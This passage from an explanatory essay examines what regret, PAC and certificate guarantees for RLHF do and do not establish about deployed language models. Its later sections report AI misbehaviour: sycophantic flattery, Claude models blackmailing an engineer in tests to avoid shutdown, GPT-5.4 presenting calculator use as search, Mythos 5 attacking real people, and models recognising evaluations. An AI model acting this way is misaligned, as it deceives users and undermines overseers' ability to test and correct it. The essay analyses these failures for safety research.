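The theorem requires $g$ to be at most 1, so these numbers are the smallest possible values of $1/c$. In practice $g$ is probably far below 1, and $g = 0.1$ makes each value 100 times larger. A small $B$ is also unrealistic. With $B = 1$, the best response beats the worst in at most 88% of comparisons, but people would prefer a correct answer to gibberish nearly every time. With $B = 5$, the best response can win up to 99.995% of these comparisons.

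No learner can lose more than $\Delta_{\max}$ per round, so the limit is uninformative until training has run more than $\ln(2N)/c$ rounds. For reference, Google DeepMind's experiment on choosing comparisons used up to 200,000 prompts. The theorem proves that regret eventually stops growing, but the simulation is much better evidence that it can stop soon.

Kang gives no stopping rule for deciding when the learner has identified the best responses. The proof implies a crude one, which is to stop after $\ln(2N/\delta)/c$ rounds, when the probability of a wrong first choice has fallen to $\delta$. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, $\eta = B = 1$, $g = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 2.9 billion comparisons. The developer would also have to know $g$, and the rule would not account for whether the actual problem was easy.

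### What the bound leaves out

Temperature-zero regret does not count the responses that people see during training. In the three-response example with $\eta = 1$, a learner that has found the best response still gives one of the other two more than half the time. Its ordinary regret grows by about 0.18 per round forever, even though its chance of recommending the wrong response falls exponentially.

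A released model might not give the top-ranked response either. Suppose the reference policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, and B's reward is higher by 1. With $\eta = 1$, the trained policy still gives A about 77% of the time. The learned reward ranks B first, so temperature-zero regret is zero, but a model that always gave its most probable response would give A. To get B, the developer would have to generate several responses and pick the one with the highest learned reward. But that removes the penalty at the last step, and the penalty protects against responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

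### Gaps, reward classes and the reference policy

The fast rates for the penalised objective do not require a minimum gap, but bounded temperature-zero regret does. Two equally good phrasings of the same answer violate this assumption. Kang replies that developers can often treat imperceptible differences in quality as no difference, which seems reasonable for paraphrases. But even in the small simulation, Kang's program rejected 46 randomly generated problems before it found one with a gap of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts it checked. The assumption may be stricter than necessary, because regret also levelled off, though sometimes later, in another simulation with a gap of only 0.02.

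The guarantees also require the candidates to include the true reward or a close approximation to it. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) relax this requirement in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. Their regret bound includes a term for how far the candidates are from the true reward, and the bound reduces to the logarithmic one when one candidate is exactly right. This term can't correct misleading feedback.

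The dependence on the reference policy is harder to avoid. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2025), Xie, Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two responses in which the reference policy very rarely gives the better one. Every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\frac12 e^{\eta/8}$ rounds falls short of the best by at least $1/8$, with a probability that does not shrink as the penalty weakens. The number of rounds is about 134,000 for $\eta = 100$ and 36 billion for $\eta = 200$. The exponential factors in the bounds for greedy learners are therefore not just a weakness of the proofs. Xie and colleagues address the problem by adding an exploration bonus to DPO, so with a weak penalty the learner again has to look for good responses deliberately.

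A strong penalty avoids this problem but preserves the reference policy's faults. Suppose the reference gives a harmful response to some prompt 1% of the time, and that this response has reward 0 while every other has reward 1. With $\eta = 1$, the best policy under the penalised objective still gives the harmful response 0.37% of the time. A learner that matched this policy would have zero regularised regret, and an identification algorithm could correctly certify that policy as optimal.

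## What an instance-dependent guarantee states, term by term

An instance-dependent guarantee for identification usually states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the output policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal after $C(M,\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta)$ episodes, where $M$ is the learning problem. Here $\delta$ bounds the probability that the training run outputs a policy that isn't $\varepsilon$-optimal, $\varepsilon$ bounds how far that policy's average return can fall below the optimum, and $C$ scales the length of training. None of these terms limits how often the released model fails, though a developer could easily read the guarantee that way.

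Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their algorithm MOCA. The short form leaves out a factor of $H^2$, some logarithms and a separate term that grows as $1/\varepsilon$ and polynomially in the numbers of states, actions and steps. Unless the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is very small, that term could be the largest part of the bound.

### Delta is a chance over training runs

$\delta$ limits the chance that a training run ends with a policy that misses the target. The developer releases the policy from one run to every user. If that run misses the target, all users are affected, and the guarantee places no limit on how bad the policy is.

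Lowering $\delta$ increases the bound only slowly, because the main term grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$. A smaller $\delta$ makes the developer more confident in the same claim about the policy, but a stronger claim requires a smaller $\varepsilon$.

### Epsilon bounds an average

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ limits only the average loss over all the situations that arise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a model can meet this standard by giving a slightly worse answer to every prompt, or by answering 99% of prompts perfectly and failing completely on the rest. In the second case, the model might fail the same group of users every time.

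### C is the number of episodes, and nobody knows it in advance

Wagenmaker and colleagues call their version of $C$ the gap-visitation complexity:

$$C(M,\varepsilon) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \min_{\pi}\ \max_{s,a}\ \min\Big\{\frac{1}{w\,\tilde\Delta^2},\ \frac{W^2}{w\,\varepsilon^2}\Big\} + \frac{H^2\,|\mathrm{OPT}(\varepsilon)|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $w$ is the probability that an exploring policy $\pi$ reaches situation $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. $W$ is the situation's reachability, the highest probability any policy has of reaching it at that step. $\tilde\Delta$ is the action's gap, except that a unique best action, whose own gap is zero, is assigned the gap of the second-best action.

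The first term inside the minimum is roughly the number of episodes needed to find out that an action is inferior. This takes about $1/\tilde\Delta^2$ trials, and each episode provides a trial only with probability $w$.

The second term is roughly the number of trials needed to show that choosing the action would do too little harm to matter. A mistake in a situation that arises with probability at most $W$ lowers the average by at most $W$ times the gap. The learner therefore only has to measure the action's value to within about $\varepsilon/W$, which takes about $W^2/\varepsilon^2$ trials. Taking the minimum of the two terms means that the learner can stop studying an action once it has run enough trials for either one.

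The rest of the formula combines these sample counts. For each of the $H$ steps, it uses the exploring policy that minimizes the count for the action needing the most samples, then adds up the results. The set $\mathrm{OPT}(\varepsilon)$ contains the actions for which $W\tilde\Delta/3$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The learner can't distinguish these from the best action at this tolerance, so the last term counts the samples needed to check that their combined loss isn't too large.

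$C$ differs between algorithms. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that every version depends on gaps and on the chances of reaching each situation, as BSAD's does. Without a general lower bound for each instance, it is hard to know how close any version is to the best possible.

The gaps and reachabilities are unknown before training, so a developer can't use $C$ to set a budget. The worst-case limit, $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ for MOCA's $C$, is available in advance but may be far too high.

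### A situation that arises once in a million episodes

Take a one-step problem in which some situation has a reachability of $10^{-6}$, the wrong action there has a gap of 0.1, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the exploring policy takes that action whenever the situation arises, so $w = W = 10^{-6}$. The cost of learning that the action is wrong is

$$\frac{1}{10^{-6}\times 0.1^2} = 10^8 \text{ episodes}.$$

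The cost of showing that it doesn't matter is

$$\frac{(10^{-6})^2}{10^{-6}\times 0.01^2} = 0.01 \text{ episodes},$$

which is in effect none. The minimum is the second number, so the learner can satisfy the guarantee without ever having seen the situation.

If the model gives a billion responses a day, that situation arises 1,000 times daily. The following table repeats the calculation for other reachabilities.

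| Reachability | Episodes to learn the right action | Episodes to show that it doesn't matter | Times a day in a billion responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 million |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1 million | 1 | 100,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 100 million | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Below a reachability of 0.1, which is $\varepsilon$ divided by the gap, the guarantee no longer requires the learner to know the right action.

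In every row but the first, the action belongs to $\mathrm{OPT}(\varepsilon)$, so the last term of the formula adds $1/\varepsilon^2 = 10{,}000$ episodes. But those episodes would reach the rarest situation only 0.01 times on average, so the learner would almost certainly learn nothing about it from them.

A larger gap doesn't help much. If the wrong response in the rare situation were a complete failure, with a gap of 1, the model could fail 1,000 times a day and the average loss from these failures would be $10^{-6}$ per response, still 10,000 times smaller than the tolerance.

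If the developer instead demands a much smaller $\varepsilon$, below about $3\times10^{-8}$, the rare action leaves $\mathrm{OPT}(\varepsilon)$ and the learner needs $10^8$ episodes to study it properly. Dependence on the instance is most valuable here, because a worst-case bound would grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, to about $10^{15}$ episodes. However, the separate term that grows as $1/\varepsilon$ would also be at least in the tens of millions.

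Exact identification, where $\varepsilon = 0$, has no second way out. For a one-step problem, Wagenmaker and colleagues give its complexity as

$$\max_s \frac{1}{W(s)}\sum_a\frac{1}{\Delta(s,a)^2},$$

where the sum runs over the inferior actions. With two actions and a gap of 0.1, a one-in-a-million situation costs $10^8$ episodes, and a one-in-a-billion situation $10^{11}$. The cost grows without limit as a situation becomes rarer, which is why they call the exact bound "vacuous" for situations that are very hard to reach. Users might never meet such a situation, yet it would determine the length of the whole training run.

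Only about 100 of the $10^8$ episodes teach the learner anything about the rare situation. If the developer can produce the situation on purpose, by writing the prompt or by breaking a build as in the earlier two-branch example, its reachability in training is 1 and the learner needs only about 100 episodes in total. Rare situations therefore require many episodes mainly when nobody has anticipated them.

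For language models, nearly every exact prompt is rare, so treating each prompt as a separate situation would put almost every action into $\mathrm{OPT}(\varepsilon)$. With a million equally common prompts and two responses to each, the last term alone is $2\times10^{10}$ episodes, the same as the worst-case limit. A useful bound would have to apply to a learner that generalises from one prompt to another. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes instance-dependent identification with such generalisation as almost entirely unexplored. PEDEL is an exception for linear problems, but it is far from practical.

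### What the stopping rule certifies

MOCA's theorem guarantees that when the algorithm stops, its policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$. It also bounds the number of episodes the algorithm takes to stop, and the gaps appear only in this bound.

The stopping rule therefore works without knowledge of the gaps. MOCA needs $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as inputs, and it discards actions once its data show that they are inferior. This happens sooner on an easy problem, and the developer doesn't have to determine before or after the run whether the problem is easy.

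An instance-dependent guarantee therefore certifies no more about the released model than a worst-case guarantee with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. In both cases the developer gets a policy with a bounded average loss. The instance-dependent guarantee can require fewer samples, which matters for alignment if the developer uses the samples saved to reach a smaller $\varepsilon$.

### What a regret bound certifies instead

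A regret bound limits the total loss during learning but implies little about the last policy, as the earlier example of a learner with a bad millionth episode illustrates. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that the bound doesn't show when the current policy is good, because it limits the sum of the losses without revealing which of them are small. Uniform-PAC guarantees also leave open when the bad episodes happen. An identification guarantee covers the policy at the moment the algorithm stops, but provides no information about earlier policies.

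### Policy certificates

Dann and colleagues fill this gap with algorithms that output an optimality certificate before each episode, which is a bound on how far the next policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The algorithms also output an interval that contains the policy's expected reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the certificates in the run are correct.

To calculate a certificate, the algorithm keeps an upper bound on what the best policy could achieve and a lower bound on what its current policy achieves. If no policy can average more than 0.92 and the current one averages at least 0.85, the loss is at most 0.07. BPI-UCRL uses a similar comparison to decide when to stop.

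An algorithm could make its certificates correct by always reporting the largest possible loss, so Dann and colleagues also require a limit on either the sum of the certificates or the number of episodes in which the certificate exceeds any given size. The second limit is stronger and implies uniform-PAC, regret and identification guarantees. The developer can watch the certificate fall and stop when it is small enough, without choosing $\varepsilon$ beforehand. Steier recommends this as a rule for deployment.

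For problems with few states and actions, their algorithm ORLC has a certificate above $\varepsilon$ in at most about

$$\left(\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

episodes, without constants and smaller logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 40 actions, 5 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 18 million episodes. This is a worst-case limit, so the certificates could become small much sooner, but it is a lot for such a tiny problem.

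A second algorithm calculates a separate certificate for each context, such as a patient's medical background. After treating thousands of typical patients, it might certify a loss of at most 0.02 for the next typical patient but no better than 0.6 for someone with an unusual combination of illnesses, whom a doctor could then treat instead. This is more useful in rare situations than a bound on the average loss, because the certified bound can stay large where the learner has little relevant data.

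Dann and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, where the mix of contexts changed after 2 million of 4 million episodes. The policy's true loss jumped after the change, and so did the certificates, although the algorithm never observed that loss. The correlation between the two was 0.94, so the certificates were a good warning signal in this simulation, even where they were too cautious to be good estimates.

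These certificates still bound an expected reward. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 1, that chance adds only $10^{-6}$ to the expected loss, so the certificate can be very small despite the risk. Dann and colleagues suggest certificates for the worst outcomes as future work. Their second algorithm also requires rewards and transition probabilities to be linear in known features of the context, so in its current form it is unsuitable for a large language model.

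### Testing the final model directly

A developer can also test the trained model directly, without analyzing the learning algorithm. If the model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $np = \ln 20 \approx 3$. So a developer who sees no failures in $n$ trials can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

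| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day allowed at a billion responses | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 | 37% |
| 10 million | 0.3 per million | 300 | 0.005% |

If the model always fails in the rare situation described above, a million random tests would still miss the failure more than a third of the time.

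Even so, the million tests are much better evidence about complete failures than the identification guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which would allow 10 million such failures a day. The tests also require no assumptions about how the model learned, but they count only failures the tester can recognise.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests on this scale. The method takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last response and has the new model write a replacement. The research covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and its estimates of how often each would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and at a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000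 times a day.

Some estimates were also much worse than the typical one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that GPT-5.4 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search 35.2 times per 100,000 responses, compared with a predicted 1.7. The paper attributes the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. The $3/n$ rule accounts only for bad luck in sampling, so more tests in the same simulation would not have corrected this error.

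### Estimating failures that are too rare to observe

Several recent methods estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures to occur at their natural frequency. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first show that checking one answer per prompt can miss harmful responses. They asked Llama-3.1-8B a set of 313 harmful questions, and its most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

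Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws responses from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered version gives a particular harmful response 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Each such response then counts as a thousandth of a failure. 500 samples would include about 50 of these, which together count as 0.05 failures, and 0.05/500 is the original model's rate of 0.01%. Direct sampling would usually produce no such response in 500 attempts. In their experiments, importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

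Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure whether safety training has made a failure rarer. In their main example, a model should compare two secret codes in a way that always takes the same time, because the timing of an ordinary comparison can leak information. Two thousand attempts typically show no failures before or after the training. They write that "zero is not a rate", and two zeros can't show whether the training worked.

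The method calculates how training changed the probability of each token, then reverses that change and continues past the original model. At one such setting, the model failed 124 times in 1,024 attempts. The method uses the probabilities of those failing responses to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the setting moves back towards the trained model, then extrapolates to estimate the trained model's failure rate. With about 1,000 labelled attempts, it can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a nearly straight line from the altered setting to the trained model. It can also go wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the trained one.

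Two other methods don't alter the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) spend more of their samples on continuing partial responses that seem to be heading for a failure. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) need only a model's responses and work through increasing levels of severity. If 10% of prompts reach the first level, and 10% of those that reach each level also reach the next, the fifth level has a probability of one in 100,000, but no step requires observing anything rarer than one in ten. The result depends on how they generate the prompts, so they warn against reading it as a failure rate among real users.

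For failures that depend on the prompt, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to cause the failure, then extrapolates from the ten most dangerous prompts to the worst one that would turn up in a much larger set. When it used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of tests, its forecasts underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time. The paper tested increases of up to a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would be a millionfold increase.

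*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that this method usually overestimates the risk, which is the safer mistake, but can underestimate it when the test prompts miss a rare type of prompt that often causes failures. The one-in-a-million situation is such a case, because a sample of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it, and a developer who didn't know about it would have no reason to generate it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore argues for methods that estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without first finding an input that causes it.

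## Why the guarantee may not hold for the deployed model

A guarantee for either objective applies to a particular learning problem, and the deployed model may face a different one. The training feedback may not have measured what people value, users may bring tasks that weren't part of training, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ don't reflect any of these problems, because the theorems assume that none of them occur.

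### A reward model that is accurate on average

Developers can check a reward model by measuring its average error on ratings they kept out of its training. A low average error offers limited reassurance, because the deployed model's training favours responses that the reward model overrates. This problem is called error-regret mismatch. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, which sets out a programme for a mathematical theory of how AI systems learn goals, lists a paper on it, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

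A small case is enough to produce it. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The good one has a true reward of 0.9 and makes up 99.9% of the rated data. The bad one has a true reward of 0 and makes up the other 0.1%. The reward model scores the good response correctly but gives the bad one a 1. Its average error is

$$0.999\times 0 + 0.001\times 1 = 0.001,$$

yet a policy that maximises the predicted reward gives the bad response every time and loses 0.9.

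A small enough average error does guarantee a good policy. Let $e$ be the average error and $m$ the rarest response's share of the data. The errors on any two responses then add up to at most $e/m$, so the policy that maximises predicted reward can't lose more than that. In the example, the mistake becomes impossible once the average error falls below 0.0009. But if the bad response made up only one in a million ratings, the error would have to be below 0.0000009. For any fixed error a developer accepts, there is some dataset where the resulting policy could still be very bad.

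The KL penalty helps if it is strong. In the following table, the reference policy gives the bad response 0.1% of the time, and a larger $\eta$ again means a weaker penalty. In the last column, the reward model scores the bad response at 10 instead of 1, which raises the average error only to 0.01.

| $\eta$ | Share of the bad response if its score is 1 | Share if its score is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 0.25% |
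| 1 | 0.11% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.27% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 96% | almost 100% |

Collecting feedback on the policy's own responses, as online RLHF does, is a good way to correct errors in predicting what raters will prefer. With $\eta = 100$ and a score of 1, the bad response would make up 96% of the next batch. The average error would rise from 0.001 to about 0.96 on that batch, and the next update could correct it. More feedback doesn't help if the raters themselves prefer the bad response.

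According to the research agenda, every method of learning rewards, including RLHF, depends on assumptions about ethics and human psychology that are unlikely to be exactly right. The agenda also leaves open whether RLHF would arrive at a good reward function even if it ran forever.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

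For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 1 and a flattering one at 0.4, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9 on average. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal $1-w$, the honest answer scores $1-0.5w$ and the flattering one $0.4+0.5w$, so the flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.6. If $w$ starts at 0.4, an increase of 0.15 leaves the honest answer ahead. A second increase of the same size brings $w$ to 0.7, and the best policy under the combined reward is then the flattering one.

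Even if the learner could predict both signals perfectly, an identification algorithm would return the flattering policy with whatever confidence the developer asked for. The failure in this example therefore doesn't come from too little data.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The user trial could hardly correct the training signal, since both relied on users' approval. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. The company called its account of the causes an early assessment, so it is uncertain exactly how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

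Real use did expose the fault quickly. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But people decided to reverse the release, whereas a learner that kept maximising the same mix of signals would have continued to flatter users.

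This failure is therefore more dangerous for a system that minimises regret on live feedback than for one that identifies a policy from expert labels. The first system must learn from users' immediate reactions, while a developer who pays for labels can ask experts to check facts and consider whether an answer would still seem helpful a month later. If the experts also reward flattery, identification has no advantage, and the released model repeats their mistake across its responses.

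### When people disagree about the best response

Even accurate feedback may not identify a single best policy. After OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that one default personality can't capture every preference of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others in a direct comparison. There isn't always one. Suppose a third of users rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. With equal numbers of comparisons, it would fit the same reward to all three. BSAD, the algorithm that identifies actions through duels, would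 never stop, since every action clearly loses to one of its rivals.

A von Neumann winner is a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any single response. If $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers $a$ to $b$, with one half for a response against itself, the mixture $p$ must satisfy

$$\sum_a p(a)\,P(a\succ b) \ge \tfrac12 \quad\text{for every } b.$$

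Such a mixture always exists when there are finitely many responses. In the example, it gives each response a third of the time. For instance, it wins against B with probability $(2/3 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2$.

This gives a learner a well-defined target, but perhaps not a very good one. Both kinds of winner depend on how many people prefer a response, not on how much they gain or lose. If 60% of users gain 0.1 from response A and 40% lose 1, A is the Condorcet winner, but choosing it leaves users worse off by 0.34 on average. Majorities can mislead here for the same reason that single comparisons misled the learner choosing between a safe and a risky action.

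For matters of taste, a better answer is to treat the user as part of the situation, as the tutoring chatbot does when it learns each student's preferred style. In the circular example, every user could then get their first choice, whereas the von Neumann winner gives each user their last choice a third of the time. Personalisation makes disagreement less of a problem for both objectives, but it requires learning more about each person. It can't settle what to do when someone's preference is bad for them or for others, and the preference for flattery may be one of these.

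### New prompts, new tools and longer tasks

Even a perfect reward only determines what the model learns in the situations it encounters. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that infinitely many functions fit the same training data but differ elsewhere. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture, optimiser and other design choices.

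Suppose a share $s$ of the situations in use are of a kind that never arose in training. A policy with an average loss of at most $\varepsilon$ in training could then have an average loss in use as high as

$$s + (1-s)\,\varepsilon,$$

if the most it can lose in one situation is 1. With $s = 10\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.109. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one in a million only lowers it to 0.1. Situations that are rare in training at least get cheaper to study with more samples, but no amount of training on the old distribution covers these.

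A new tool changes the learning problem because it adds actions and consequences. A guarantee for a model that could only write text gives no bound once the model can also send that text to someone. Longer tasks also give the model more chances to make mistakes. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, a 20-step task succeeds 98% of the time and a 2,000-step task only about 14%. That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the model is as reliable at step 1,500 as in the short tasks it trained on.

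Trained models handle many new situations well, so the worst case is not typical. The practical question is which kinds of training carry over to new situations.

### Training for the test and training that carried over

Anthropic encountered the problem of new tools with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat without tools. That training had been sufficient for chatbots but didn't reliably carry over to agents.

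The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of dilemmas much like those in the test, in which the assistant always refused to do wrong. They then had a model write the responses under extra instructions about ethics, which made the moral reasoning in the refusals more explicit, and removed those instructions before training. A separate dataset contained ordinary conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice. The misalignment rate is the average over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

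| Additional training | Size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two methods do equally well on this test. But on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations, training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such dilemmas, shows the same pattern. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations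 far from its training.

The quality of the advice mattered. Each response was finally rewritten to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although they looked nothing like the test. Adding tool definitions to chat training sped up improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. These gains persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

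This is encouraging evidence that principles can carry over better than demonstrations. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of another Anthropic team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

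*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The result is compatible with Lindsey's remark, because all ten failures already had public benchmarks. Developers can apparently fix a fault they know how to measure, and the fix works somewhat beyond the setting it was developed in, but this is less help with faults nobody has thought to measure.

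A change in tasks hurts identification more than regret minimisation, because all of identification's evidence comes from before the change, while a learner that keeps updating also gets feedback on the new tasks. But an update that teaches a model to use a new tool might weaken what it learned about using the old ones safely. UK AISI lists how fast models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

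### Models that recognise tests

Even direct tests of the final model are reliable only if it behaves the same way in tests as in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose two policies behave equally well whenever they recognise a test, but only one of them behaves well in real use. If they always recognise tests, any set of test results is equally likely under both. A developer who began with a 10% suspicion of having the bad policy should therefore still have a 10% suspicion after a million perfect results. A smaller $\delta$ or a longer test doesn't change this, because the tests never sample how the policies behave in real use.

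Tests still provide some evidence if the model recognises only some of them as tests. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, fails at rate $p$ otherwise, and recognises a share $q$ of tests. Its failure rate in testing is then $(1-q)p$. If it passes all $n$ tests, the earlier $3/n$ rule gives 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/((1-q)n)$.

| Share of tests recognised | Upper limit on $p$ after a million clean tests |
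|---|---|
| 0% | 3 per million |
| 50% | 6 per million |
| 96% | 75 per million |
| 99.9% | 3,000 per million |
| 100% | None |

The 96% row is an illustration, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is, and neither thought has to change what the model does. A developer also needs to know how often the model has the same suspicion in real conversations. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from real conversations.

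A more general bound accounts for this. Mix equal numbers of tests and real cases, and let $a$ be the accuracy of the best guess the model could make about which is which. Anyone who saw only the model's failures could also guess, by answering "real" after each failure and "test" otherwise. That guess has an accuracy of one half plus half the difference between the two failure rates. It can't be more accurate than $a$, so

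$$\text{failure rate in use} \le \text{failure rate in tests} + (2a-1).$$

If the best guess is right 55% of the time, the failure rate in use could be ten percentage points higher than in tests. Ruling out a difference of more than one in a million would require the best guess to be right at most 50.00005% of the time. Tests built from real conversations, such as OpenAI's simulated deployments, make the bound more useful by reducing $a$, but they are unlikely to reduce it that far.

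This bound covers every policy, including those that behave most differently in testing and deployment. But a model can recognise every test and still behave consistently, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance. Claude is meant to behave this way under its constitution, but it is less clear whether it does. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That estimate would be more informative than another measurement of how often the model suspects a test.

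Models also make the opposite mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied the UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people on the internet. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for believing this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed nobody was real. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves less weight, because a model that behaves well only when watched would also behave well then.

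Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

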